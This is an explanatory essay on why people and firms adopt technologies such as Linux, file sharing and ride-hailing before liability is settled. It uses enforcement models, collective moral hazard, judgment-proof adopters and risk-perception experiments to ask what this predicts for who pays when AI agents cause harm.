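# How Communities Adopt Technologies Before Liability Is Settled, and What This Predicts for AI Agents

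## What unresolved liability means, and the cases compared

People and firms often adopt a technology before courts or legislatures have settled who pays when it causes harm or infringes someone's rights. For example, millions of people swapped music over the internet, companies ran their servers on free software whose ownership others disputed, and passengers paid to ride in strangers' cars without knowing whose insurance covered them. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or making purchases without a person approving each step, are now spreading in similar conditions. Economists, lawyers and psychologists have studied how adopters (the people, projects and firms that take up a technology) behave before liability is settled. Their work mainly helps explain when individual adopters give too little weight to a loss that could fall on all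 of them at once.

The SCO Group, a Utah software company, claimed the rights to Unix, a long-established commercial operating system, and believed that Linux, a free operating system written by programmers all over the world, contained copied Unix code. In May 2003, SCO warned companies that had adopted Linux that legal liability "may also rest with the end user" (*Letter To Linux Customers*, 2003). According to Galli (2003), in *Distributors Unfazed by SCOs Warnings*, the letter went to the chief executives of 1,500 large companies.

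Suppose one of them ran a retail chain with a few hundred Linux servers. Linux worked and cost little. SCO had already sued IBM, but its letter did not identify specific lines of code or name a sum of money. Moving the servers to another system would cost a known amount now, while the lawsuit might never come. The retailer's lawyers could not say whether Linux infringed anything, whether SCO would sue a retailer, or whether the retailer or its Linux supplier would pay if it did. SCO stressed this last risk by pointing out that Linux distributors gave customers no warranty about the legal status of the code.

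### Kinds of liability

Liability is a legal duty to pay for, or put right, a harm or an infringement. How burdensome it is depends largely on what the claimant has to prove.

Under negligence, a person is liable only for failing to take reasonable care, like the motorist who causes a crash while looking at a phone. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress, describes two limits that matter for new technology. Defendants are typically liable only for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated, and courts are less willing to hear negligence claims over purely financial losses such as lost revenue. When a tool is new, nobody yet knows what counts as using it carefully or which accidents its users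 should foresee, and much of the damage that software does is purely financial.

Under strict liability, a party can be liable however careful it was. Patent infringement works this way, so a company that invents a method on its own still infringes an earlier patent on it, even if it has never heard of that patent. Product liability, the best-known branch of strict liability, makes the seller of a defective product pay anyone the defect injures. If a kettle's handle snaps and the spill scalds its owner, the owner need not prove that the seller was careless. One reason the courts give is that a business can usually bear or insure the loss more easily than its customer. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) recounts that many US courts confined the doctrine to physical goods such as cars and drugs, though some have recently applied it to software.

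A person can also owe money for what somebody else did. An employer pays when its driver causes a crash while making deliveries, but ordinarily not when the driver crashes on a private errand. Secondary liability makes a supplier or service answer for its users' unlawful acts. In US copyright law it takes two forms. Vicarious liability falls on someone who profits directly from an infringement and had the power to stop it, such as the owner of a venue where bands perform songs without permission. Contributory liability falls on someone who intends the infringement and helps it happen.

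Courts have changed when a supplier is liable for its users' copyright infringement. The makers of the Betamax video recorder escaped liability in 1984 because the machine had substantial lawful uses. Grokster, a distributor of file-sharing software, lost in 2005 because it had encouraged its users to infringe. The US Supreme Court held in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) that knowing about users' infringement is not enough to make a supplier liable. Cox, an internet provider, had kept serving customers whom record companies had repeatedly reported for infringement, and a jury had awarded those companies $1 billion. The Court threw out the finding of contributory liability because Cox had neither encouraged the infringement nor sold a service tailored to it. Users remain liable after a ruling like this, but they may be too numerous or too poor to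 be worth suing.

### Three ways liability stays unresolved

Liability is unresolved when it is unclear whether a use is unlawful, who would have to pay, or whether anyone will enforce a claim. These doubts often occur together, as they did in the SCO letter, but they have different causes and are resolved in different ways.

Sometimes the rule is unclear. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, observe that much of the law relies on words such as "reasonable" and "substantial", so when people act, they have only a rough idea of how a court will judge them. A precise rule leaves the same doubt when the facts are uncertain. For example, a driver with a faulty speedometer cannot be sure of staying under a speed limit of 60 miles an hour.

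In other situations the rule is well known but rarely enforced. Most speeding drivers, for example, get no ticket. *Tolerated Use* (Wu, 2008) uses its title phrase for copying that is "technically infringing, but nonetheless tolerated". It notes that lawmakers have usually settled past waves of mass infringement with compulsory licences, which let anyone use a work under terms set by law.

The remaining possibility is that the harm clearly deserves compensation but nobody knows who owes it. Legal scholarship on uncertainty has studied this situation less. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov distinguish uncertainty about the law, the facts, the chance of detection and the size of the penalty, and in all four, the party who would pay is known. When a technology passes through several companies before it reaches its user, the main dispute may be over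 who is liable.

A little arithmetic shows why the distinction is worth keeping. Let *q* be the probability that the use is unlawful, *e* the probability that a claimant pursues this adopter, *s* the share of the bill that this adopter ends up paying, and *L* the size of the bill. The expected cost to the adopter is then

*q* × *e* × *s* × *L*.

An adopter who faces a 30 percent chance that the use is unlawful, a 1 percent chance of being pursued, and a $1 million bill with nobody to share it has an expected cost of $3,000. The expected cost is the same if the use is clearly unlawful and the chance of being pursued is 0.3 percent, or if an accident has a 0.6 percent chance of happening and the adopter expects to pay half the bill. Feldman and Teichman (2009) write in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?* that economists have generally treated such probabilities as interchangeable,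 but they question whether people do the same.

Even for an adopter that calculates perfectly, the factors change in different ways. A single judgment can raise *q* from 30 to 100 percent on the same day for everyone who made the same choice. The chance that claimants pursue a case depends on how many investigators and lawyers they can afford, so it tends to change slowly. An adopter can change its share by signing a contract or buying insurance, without any change in the law.

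### Where each case falls

Music file sharing is mostly a case of rare enforcement. From the end of the 1990s, people used programs such as Napster to copy songs directly from one another's computers. US copyright law gave the owners a clear claim, with damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Owners did sue individuals, but the US Supreme Court remarked in the Cox case that, with copying so common, pursuing each infringer "does little to stem the tide". The record companies' monitoring firm sent Cox, just one internet provider, 163,148 notices of infringement in about two years. The law was less certain for the suppliers of the software than for its users.

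Nobody can check in advance whether software infringes a patent, which gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention. Lemley (2008), in *Ignoring Patents*, compares a technology company with a person building a house. The builder first confirms ownership of the land, and the bank will not lend without a title search. But a computer product may combine thousands of components, each possibly covered by several people's patents, and the United States had issued more than 2.5 million patents in the preceding twenty years. Lawyers tell engineers not to read patents, because a company that knew of a patent risks a finding of wilful infringement and triple damages. That advice makes sense for the company, but it ensures that the uncertainty persists. Enforcement is also rare, and Chien (2014), in *Holding Up and Holding Out*, uses "hold-out" for the practice of routinely ignoring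 patents because the odds of getting caught are small.

The SCO dispute over Linux involved different rights, mainly copyright and contract, but users were again unable to look up whether they were liable. The next case also involves Linux, which its programmers release under the GNU General Public License, or GPL. This licence lets anyone run and change the software, but anyone who distributes it must make the source code, the human-readable form of the program, available to recipients on the same terms. A manufacturer that sells home routers containing GPL software and keeps the code to itself breaks those terms. For years, though, no court had ruled on whether the terms were binding, and the claimants were mostly volunteers.

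Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft use a phone app to match passengers with people driving their own cars. From the start, it was unclear whether the companies were taxi operators, which needed licences and commercial insurance, or only software firms, which arguably needed neither. It was also unclear whether they employed their drivers, which would make them liable for the drivers' crashes. Insurance could leave a gap as well. If a driver with the app open hit a cyclist while waiting for a request, the driver's own insurer could refuse to pay because the car was at work, and the company could reply that no ride had begun, leaving it unclear who owed the cyclist compensation.

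AI agents raise the same problem of who pays, but more parties could be liable. If a firm's agent deletes a customer's records, the customer may seek compensation from the company that trained the underlying model, the one that built it into an application, the firm that deployed the agent, or the employee who gave the instruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes responsibility as spread across these parties and harms as difficult to trace to particular design choices, partly because developers do not publish full information about how they manage risk. When an agent writes software, the code may also reproduce someone's protected work, and the rule on this is unclear.

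### Losses that strike everyone at once

A tail risk is an unlikely but very large loss. It is collective when the loss would strike many or all adopters together. Collective and independent risks are easy to confuse because their average losses can be identical. If a thousand firms each have an independent 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million, about ten lose the money in a typical year, and the chance that none do is less than one in 20,000. If a single court ruling would impose the loss on all of them, again with a 1 percent chance a year, the average is still ten losses a year. But there is a 99 percent chance that no firm loses anything in a given year, and about a 90 percent chance that none does in a decade. A firm that judges the risk by its neighbours' losses will therefore think the technology is safe until they all lose money at once.

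The cases differ a good deal in how much of their risk is of this kind.

| Case | Who would hold the claim | What could strike many adopters together |
|---|---|---|
| Music file sharing | Record companies and other copyright owners | Little: lawsuits reach users one at a time, though a ruling against the supplier can close the service |
| Linux and the SCO claim | One company | A ruling that Linux contains Unix code |
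| Software patents | Any patent owner, including firms that make no products | A court order against a component that many products share |
| GPL | The programmers who wrote the code | A ruling on how far the licence reaches into software combined with GPL code |
| Ride-hailing | Injured people, drivers and city regulators | A ruling that drivers are employees or that the service needs taxi licences |
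| AI agents | Customers and outsiders whom an agent harms, and owners of copied code | A ruling that makes every deploying firm answer for its agents, or one fault in a widely used model |

Discounting a loss means giving it less weight in a decision than its probability times its full size. People can ignore a risk without discounting it. For example, a student who shares songs and never thinks about lawsuits may be giving that risk about the right weight if the chance of being sued is minute.

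### The adopter who will not pay and the adopter who misjudges

Discounting has two different sources, and one is an inability to pay. A start-up with $200,000 in assets might be considering a tool that carries a 1 percent chance of a $50 million judgment. The expected liability is $500,000. But the start-up is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too little to pay what a court could award. It can lose at most $200,000, so its own expected loss is $2,000. It goes ahead without having made any mistake, and the people it harms bear the rest of the loss.

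A large company with ample assets considers the same tool. It would have to pay a $50 million judgment in full, but its managers have never seen one that size and put the chance at one in ten thousand, which makes the expected cost $5,000. The company also goes ahead, but because its managers have underestimated the risk.

The two decisions look alike from outside, so adoption figures alone are a poor guide to motive. Better information about the odds should change the large company's decision but not the start-up's. A rule that every user must carry insurance would affect the start-up's decision, because its premium would make it pay for the risk. An indemnity, a contractual promise by one party to cover another's legal losses, complicates the comparison. A customer with a solid indemnity from its supplier has good reason to worry less, and the loss is still accounted for if the supplier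 has priced it in. If the supplier is itself judgment-proof or has misjudged the odds, the indemnity only transfers the problem from the customer to the supplier.

Several kinds of evidence help to tell these adopters apart. Formal models show what a well-informed, self-interested adopter would do, and so how much behaviour can be explained without assuming a mistake. Laboratory experiments can fix the odds and vary who bears the loss, though the stakes are small and the participants are often students. Surveys record the reasons people give, which may not be the real ones, while tracking data records what people did and leaves their reasons to be inferred. Studies of reactions to lawsuits measure how adopters respond when the risk changes. Histories of ride-hailing and of the GPL give the order in which growth, claims and rules arrived, but not what would have happened otherwise. Including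 technologies that stalled until someone capped or settled the liability avoids studying only the ones that spread. For AI agents, contracts and insurance policies are especially useful, because companies risk money in them on their view of who will pay.

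## Theory: why the risk to each adopter falls as more people join

The chance of being sued is the factor in an adopter's expected cost that depends most directly on what other people do. A claimant with a fixed staff can bring only so many cases a year, so each new user makes a lawsuit against any existing user a little less likely. A small model shows how much adoption this can explain among people who judge the odds correctly.

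### The adoption inequality

Suppose that using a technology clearly infringes someone's rights, and that each person decides every year whether to use it. Use is worth *b* dollars a year. The rights holder can bring *K* cases a year, picks defendants at random from the *n* users, always wins, and collects a penalty *L* each time. Each user's chance of a lawsuit is then

*p*(*n*) = min(1, *K*/*n*).

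In other words, the rights holder sues everyone while there are at most *K* users, and a shrinking fraction of them after that. A person who cares only about the average outcome in dollars adopts when

*b* > *p*(*n*) × *L*.

Let the rights holder bring 1,000 cases a year, the penalty be $5,000 and the benefit be $50.

| Users | Chance of a lawsuit in a year | Expected penalty | Worth it for $50? |
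|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | $5,000 | No |
| 10,000 | 10% | $500 | No |
| 100,000 | 1% | $50 | Break-even |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | $5 | Yes |

Adopting is worthwhile only when there are more than 100,000 users, which is *K* × *L* / *b*. With 60,000 users, each expects to lose about $83 for a benefit of $50, so people drop out, and every departure raises the risk for those who stay. With 150,000 users, the expected penalty is about $33, so more people join and lower it further. The same law, penalty and staff can therefore lead to nobody using the technology or everybody using it, depending on how many people already use it. If the rights holder doubled its staff, the tipping point would move to 200,000 users. That could stop a technology with 150,000 users, but with a million users it would only raise each person's expected penalty from $5 to $10.

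In *When Brute Force Fails*, a report on crime control, Kleiman (2005) calls this fall in risk "enforcement swamping" and illustrates it with a car park. Every day, 1,000 commuters choose between paying $10 to park legally and risking a $30 ticket by parking in a space meant for shoppers. The one attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If all the commuters park illegally, each has a one in ten chance of a ticket and expects to lose $3, so nobody has a reason to pay $10. If all the others park legally, a commuter who parks illegally is certain to get a $30 ticket. Both situations are Nash equilibria, meaning that no commuter gains by being the only one to change. By the formula above, the tipping point is 300 illegal parkers.

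### Who goes first

If adoption is worthwhile only after 100,000 others have joined, the simple model cannot explain why anyone would start, because it assumes everyone gets the same benefit. In practice, some people want a technology much more than others do, and they will accept a risk that deters everyone else.

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, built a theory on such differences, using riots as the main example. The chance of arrest falls as a riot grows, and each person has a threshold, which is the share of the crowd that must already be rioting before that person joins. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%, the person with the 0% threshold breaks a window, which brings in the person with the 1% threshold, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with the 1% threshold had a 2% threshold instead, the first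 person would still break a window, but nobody would follow.

The adoption inequality gives every potential user a threshold of this kind. Suppose the rights holder still brings 1,000 cases with a $5,000 penalty, and 2,000 enthusiasts value the technology at more than $5,000 a year. They join even if no one else does, which lowers the expected penalty to $2,500. Another 8,000 people, who value the technology at $3,000, then join. With 10,000 users the expected penalty is $500, which attracts 190,000 people who value the technology at $600. The expected penalty falls to $25, and everyone who values the technology at $50 joins too. But if the 8,000 had valued it at $2,400, growth would have stopped at 2,000 users, and an observer might have concluded that the public was too law-abiding to adopt it.

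Granovetter warns against that kind of inference, since two groups with almost the same preferences can behave very differently. In another of his examples, 100 people have an average threshold of 25, and only the standard deviation (a measure of spread) varies. When it is just below 12.2, about six people end up rioting, but when it is just above 12.2, nearly everyone does.

People don't calculate as exactly as they do in these examples. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) reworked Granovetter's model and found that a little randomness in what individuals do can make the group's behaviour more predictable, because the outcome no longer depends on whether one particular person joins. The stalled technology could start spreading again if just 84 of the 8,000 people who value it at $2,400 joined on impulse, because the expected penalty would drop to $2,399 and the rest would have a reason to follow.

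Granovetter also says the model would be useless in a population where nearly everyone would either act without waiting for others or never act, because other people's choices would make no difference. He describes David Dozier's test of the model, which used records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's circumstances related to her threshold, then predicted adoption in the other five. When circumstances explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, the predictions were far better than those of standard methods, and when they explained less, the predictions were worse. Granovetter is cautious about the result because Dozier's data included some circumstances that nobody could have recorded before the adoptions began.

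### When claimants respond

The weakest assumption in the adoption inequality is that the rights holder does nothing new as violations multiply. Research on deterrence usually asks how expected penalties affect the crime rate, but *Crime Rates and Expected Sanctions* (Bar-Gill and Harel, 2001) examines how the crime rate affects expected penalties. It finds that a higher crime rate can either raise or lower the penalty an offender can expect.

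The risk to each adopter may not fall if lawsuits are profitable. If each case brings in $5,000 and costs $2,000 to run, the rights holder can use its winnings to hire more lawyers, and the number of cases can grow with the number of users. Having many users therefore protects adopters best when a case costs more to bring than the defendant can pay. A rights holder can also sue the supplier instead of its users, although the Supreme Court's ruling for Cox has made that harder in US copyright law.

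Enforcers can deter more people without adding staff by choosing targets in a known order. Kleiman's attendant could start at the front of the car park every day. The 100 drivers nearest the entrance would be certain of a ticket and would stop parking there. The attendant would then reach the cars behind them, and so on until the whole car park was clear. A rights holder could likewise announce that it will sue its heaviest users first. This works only if people notice the order and believe it, and Kleiman warns that bluffing makes an enforcer's next threat harder to believe. *Preventing Crime Waves* (2010) models enforcers who must fix their resources in advance. In that model, both low-crime and high-crime outcomes are possible, and adding resources can make crime worse.

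Another assumption is that people know the odds, *p*(*n*). People actually judge the risk from their own experience and that of people they know. If one user in 1,000 is sued each year, someone with 150 acquaintances who all use the technology has only about a 14 percent chance of knowing someone sued in a given year. Kleiman expects such perceptions to lag behind changes in enforcement. A crackdown may therefore appear to fail at first, and people may keep avoiding a technology after the danger has passed.

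The inequality still makes predictions that data could refute. Use should respond to the number of lawsuits per user, and a modest increase in lawsuits should change little once a technology is far past its tipping point. If use fell sharply after such an increase, people would be reacting to something other than the expected penalty, such as publicity or a new sense that copying was wrong. The record companies' lawsuits against people who shared music provide a test.

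### A ruling that reaches everyone

Now suppose there is also a 2 percent chance each year of a court ruling that makes every user pay $5,000. The expected cost of the ruling is $100 per user per year, whether there are ten users or ten million. A technology worth $50 a year is then not worth adopting, however many other people use it.

With a million users, an ordinary user's expected loss is $5 a year from individual lawsuits and $100 from the ruling. Someone who judges the danger by the visible cases will think it is shrinking towards nothing, even though about 95 percent of it comes from the ruling and has not shrunk. The rights holder can bring only 1,000 individual lawsuits a year, so these lawsuits can never cost users more than $5 million a year in total. The ruling would cost a million users $5 billion.

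This can happen only if the ruling reaches people without a separate case against each of them. A court order against a shared component does that, but a ruling against people who share songs does not. A ruling can also lead identifiable companies to settle because they know they would lose. The collective part of the risk is therefore greater for established firms with known addresses and money to lose than for scattered individuals.

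### Expecting leniency

Numbers could still help against a ruling if courts or lawmakers would soften it because so many people were exposed. Let *r*(*n*) be the chance that they cancel the bill when there are *n* users. The condition for adopting becomes

*b* > *p*(*n*) × *L* + *q* × (1 − *r*(*n*)) × *L*,

where *q* is the chance of the ruling. With a million users and the numbers above, adoption pays if people put the chance of relief above 55 percent. If relief becomes more likely as users multiply, there is again a tipping point, though for a different reason: the enforcer is no longer too busy to act, but unwilling to bear the consequences of acting.

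Economists have studied this expectation most closely in banking. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. It becomes collective when people expect a rescue only if many of them are in trouble together. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, analyse banks that fund long-term investments with short-term loans and get into trouble if lenders stop renewing them. The government can let a few such banks fail, but if all banks take this risk, it has little choice but to step in. The risk therefore becomes profitable for each bank because the others are taking it too.

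Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, show how a regulator ends up in this position. Their model has two banks, each of which chooses an industry to lend to. If one bank fails, the other can buy it, and little is lost because banks run banking businesses better than outsiders do. If both fail, only outsiders can buy them, and rescuing the banks may cost less than selling them to people who would run them badly. The banks can foresee this, so they lend to the same industry to make sure that if they fail, they fail together. The regulator would do better to promise never to rescue anyone, but nobody would believe the promise, because a rescue would be the sensible choice once both banks had failed. Taking most of the shares away from the rescued banks' owners might discourage banks from lending to the same industry, but owners with too small a stake may choose bad projects that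 benefit them personally.

In this model, small banks have more reason to herd than large ones. A large bank gains from investing differently because, if it survives when a small bank fails, it can buy the small one cheaply. A small bank usually cannot buy a large one. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite Jain and Gupta's study of US lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84, in which regional banks followed the lead of 24 large ones. But managers also copy one another to protect their reputations, since a mistake that everybody made is easier to excuse. Acharya and Yorulmazer accept that only evidence can settle how much each motive matters. One test would be to see what happens when lawmakers credibly rule out relief. Firms that were counting on it should pull back, while managers who were protecting their reputations would have no new reason to.

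Courts have sometimes treated a breach more leniently because it was widespread. During the 1857 banking crisis, US courts held that a bank did not commit fraud by ceasing to pay out gold and silver if the suspension was general (Nosal and Ordoñez, 2013, *Uncertainty as Commitment*). The compulsory licences that Wu describes are a similar case in copyright. Some companies, such as ride-hailing firms, have gone further and grown quickly in order to change the law.

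Even so, an adopter who counts on leniency has to survive until it arrives. Nosal and Ordoñez write that a government seldom knows at the start of a crisis whether one bank is in trouble or all of them are, so it may let the first bank fail while it finds out. They attribute the decision to let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt in September 2008 partly to this uncertainty. No bank wants to fail first, so in their model each tries to take slightly less risk than its rivals, and the excess risk disappears. The first defendant in a dispute over a new technology is in a similar position to the first failing bank, and may have paid or gone out of business before lawmakers act for everyone else.

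This restraint breaks down when one bank is much larger than the rest. The government must rescue that bank even if it fails first, so the bank takes large risks. Smaller banks take nearly as much risk because they know the large bank will probably get into trouble before they do. A small company that adopts a legally doubtful tool because a giant competitor uses it more heavily may be reasoning similarly.

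The comparison with banking fails on who bears the cost. The cost of a bank rescue is spread thinly across taxpayers, but a legislature that cancels adopters' liability takes a claim away from particular rights holders or injured people, who have strong reason to fight this. Leniency should therefore be more likely when these people are few and poorly organised, or when lawmakers can compensate them cheaply, than when they are as well organised as the record companies. Adopters therefore have reason to be less confident of relief than bankers, however many adopters there are.

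### Adopters with little to lose

So far we have assumed that every adopter can pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed adopters who cannot, like the start-up with $200,000 in assets. Suppose a person with $50,000 can use a tool that has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the person can lose at most $50,000, so their own expected cost is $50.

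Besides adopting too readily, such a person has too little reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution takes effort the user values at $48 and cuts the chance of harm to 0.01 percent. It reduces the expected harm by $9,000 but saves the user only $45, so under strict liability the user skips it. Under negligence, if the courts regard the precaution as reasonable care, taking it removes the user's whole $50 of expected liability and is worth the effort. Shavell therefore found the problem less severe under negligence. That advantage depends on the precaution taking effort rather than money. In *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, strict liability produces more care than negligence when precautions cost money. Someone who would lose everything in an accident would have lost that money anyway, so precautions are in effect cheaper.

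Insurance alone does not solve the problem. A fair premium for full cover would be $10,000, but only $50 of that would protect the user's own assets. The rest would pay for harm that victims would otherwise bear, so few people in this position would buy it. Shavell (2005) later examined rules that require people to hold minimum assets or buy insurance before engaging in a risky activity. In this example, a compulsory $10,000 premium would stop anyone who valued the tool at less than that from using it.

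Swamping is also easier when users own little. In the adoption inequality, a student who owns $500 stands to lose $500 rather than $5,000. If all users owned that little, the tipping point would fall from 100,000 users to 10,000. This assumes that a judgment takes only what people own at the time. A founder who loses a promising company, or a worker who must pay part of all future wages, can lose more than their current savings. But firms can also deliberately limit what they stand to lose by putting a risky business into a subsidiary that owns very little.

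Shavell's model predicts that, other things being equal, adopters with fewer assets will choose riskier uses, take less care and buy less insurance. If well-funded and poorly funded firms adopted a technology at the same rate and insured it to the same extent, inability to pay could not mainly explain their behaviour.

### Unclear standards can also make people too careful

Shavell assumes that everyone knows what counts as reasonable care, which is seldom true of a new technology. Calfee and Craswell showed that uncertainty about the standard can make people more careful.

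Suppose a company's use of a tool causes $10,000 of expected harm a year, and the company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a court would call its practices careless and make it pay. Its expected liability is $5,000. An extra check that costs $800 and reduces the harm by $1,000 would benefit society. But if the check did not affect the court's view, it would reduce the company's expected liability by only $500, so the company would not adopt it. A more elaborate check that costs $3,000 and also reduces the harm by $1,000 would be wasteful for society. The company would still pay for it if it impressed the court enough to cut the chance of liability to 20 percent, because its expected liability would then fall to $1,800, a saving of $3,200.

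In general, let *x* be the amount of risk a company takes, *H*(*x*) the expected harm, and *F*(*x*) the probability that a court will find that much risk unlawful. If *x*\* is the best level of risk for society as a whole, then the company's gain from taking a little more risk than that is

[1 − *F*(*x*\*)] × *H*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*) × *H*(*x*\*),

where the primes mark rates of change. The term before the minus sign is the extra harm that the company may never have to pay for, and it encourages too much risk. The term after it is the increased chance of having to pay for all the harm, including the part that a perfectly careful company would have caused, and it encourages too much caution. The result depends on which is larger. If courts charge companies only for the additional harm that their carelessness caused, the term after the minus sign disappears and uncertainty leads only to too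 much risk.

Calfee and Craswell assume that companies maximise profit and are neutral about risk, so this excess caution comes from the hope that a bit more care will sway the verdict, not from fear. Baker and Raskolnikov reach a related conclusion about enforcement, finding that uncertainty about the law hurts firms when larger departures from it are more likely to attract an investigation. Both results give companies a reason not to stand out.

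One criticism is that no evidence could disprove a theory that allows for both too much and too little caution. *Probabilistic Compliance*, a later article on legal uncertainty, describes this ambiguous result as largely undeveloped since Calfee and Craswell. In its alternative approach, lower uncertainty generally leads firms to take more compliant positions, while a market in legal advice gradually erodes compliance.

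But Calfee and Craswell's theory does make a firm prediction when a company cannot find out whether it infringes a patent. Uncertainty about the verdict should make the company less cautious, because liability for infringement is strict and extra care affects the verdict only if it avoids infringement altogether. If such companies nevertheless avoided a useful technology whose expected cost was small, they would be responding to the uncertainty itself, which none of these models allows for.

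## Experiments on how people treat rare and shared losses

Most of the models so far assume that people correctly weigh a small chance of a large loss. Experimenters can test this because they set the odds and the size of the loss.

### Learning the odds by trying

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa choices such as losing 3 points for certain or taking a 10 percent chance of losing 32, with each point worth two cents. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the certain loss. Half of the students read the odds on a screen. The others saw two buttons and could click each as often as they liked for free to see what came up, before making one choice that counted. Thirty-six percent of the students who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who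 clicked. Over six such choices, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. All the differences were consistent with people giving rare outcomes too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they learn by trying.

One reason is that people stop clicking early. The typical student clicked about 15 times per choice, or about seven times per button, and an outcome with a 10 percent chance has a 48 percent chance of not appearing in seven clicks. Of the 25 students who learned about this gamble by clicking, 12 saw the large loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Only six of the other 13 did. Students also gave more weight to recent clicks. The second half of a student's clicks predicted 75 percent of final choices, and the first half only 59 percent.

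Later experiments found the same effect, though usually smaller. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. When people chose between a risky option and a safe one, the gap was about 20 points, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were risky, the gap nearly disappeared on one measure and was much smaller on the other. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained even when people had seen the rare outcome about as often as its odds implied.

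An adopter who has never been sued is like a student who has clicked a few times without seeing the large loss. The comparison fits best when the other option is safe, as when a company chooses between disputed software and an older system that nobody disputes. If a company is choosing between two AI coding tools that raise the same copyright question, both options are risky, so its experience should distort the choice less.

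Adopters can also learn from one another, but this helps much less when they share the same risk. A year of news about 1,000 firms is like 1,000 clicks if each firm runs its own risk, but like only one click if a single ruling would affect them all. If such a ruling had a 1 percent chance each year, the firms would have to watch for about 300 years to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

Some adopters do receive a description of the risk, as the companies that got SCO's letter did, but its effect may not last. In another experiment, people knew from the start that they were choosing between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They tended to prefer the sure loss at first, but after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they tended to prefer the gamble. This suggests that a legal warning deters people most when it arrives and less with each uneventful month.

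People in the same organisation may also disagree about a risk because they learned about it differently. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents read that figure, while their doctor has vaccinated many children and has probably never seen a seizure. A company's lawyers and engineers may differ in the same way, because the lawyers read about lawsuits and the engineers have used a tool for years without trouble.

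### Insuring against unlikely losses

*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) found in experiments that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One explanation it offers is that people do not protect themselves against a loss whose probability is below some threshold.

A later experiment found the opposite, that people bought more insurance against less likely losses. Participants earned $60 in a quiz and then decided whether to insure that money in 18 gambles, knowing that one gamble, picked at random, would count. The experimenters kept the average loss constant when they changed the odds. For instance, a 1 percent chance of losing $60 and a 10 percent chance of losing $6 both cost 60 cents on average.

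Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019), in *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, ran an insurance experiment with 1,730 people, most of them online. Each participant earned $5 by typing out two passages, then chose what share of a possible loss to insure in 12 situations with different odds and prices. People insured a larger share when the loss was more likely. The experimenters also used each person's choices between lotteries to fit 17 standard models of decisions under risk. All 17 predicted that people would insure unlikely losses at least as heavily as likely ones, and all did worse than random guesses at predicting how much insurance people bought.

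Part of the disagreement may come from relying on averages. In an auction experiment with real money, people bid for insurance against a $4 loss. Average bids were close to the expected loss except when the chance of losing was only 1 percent. At those odds, some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of four cents. The same split appeared when the experimenters raised the loss to $40, and it lasted through 50 rounds. If six of ten people bid nothing to insure against the $40 loss and the other four bid $1 each, the average bid would equal the expected loss of 40 cents, even though nobody bid that amount.

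Because people choose whether to adopt a new technology, the four who worry will tend to stay away, and the six who ignore the risk will adopt. Adopters will therefore seem careless as a group, even if the whole population gives the risk the right weight on average.

People may ignore a rare loss because they barely think about it. In *Insurance demand experiments* (2022), Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor reanalyzed their data and estimated that people more often considered only full insurance or none when the loss was unlikely, although they could insure any share of it. This could help explain the split in the auction.

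Uncertainty about the odds seems to make people more cautious. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an experiment with large sums and very small chances of loss. Many people would pay nothing for insurance whether the odds were exact or vague, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the odds were vague, fewer people would pay nothing, and those willing to pay offered more. Adopters whose liability is unresolved face vague odds, so some may stay away from a technology whose expected cost is small. The models of legal uncertainty described earlier do not predict this reaction.

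In an experiment where people insured digital properties with a 5 or 15 percent chance of disaster each year, they bought insurance more often after a disaster. The increase was about what a statistician would recommend, but people gave somewhat more weight to disasters that affected their own pay than to disasters they only saw in a property's records. A company may therefore worry less about a lawsuit against a competitor than the odds justify.

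### Losses that a group must prevent together

In the experiments described so far, each person's choice affects only that person. In a collective-risk game, everyone risks a loss unless the group pays enough to prevent it. Milinski and colleagues designed such a game to study climate change. As *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes it, six players receive €40 each and have ten rounds to pay €120 into a common fund, giving nothing, €2 or €4 each time. If they reach the target, everyone keeps the money they have not paid in. If they miss it, they lose that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, which they know in advance.

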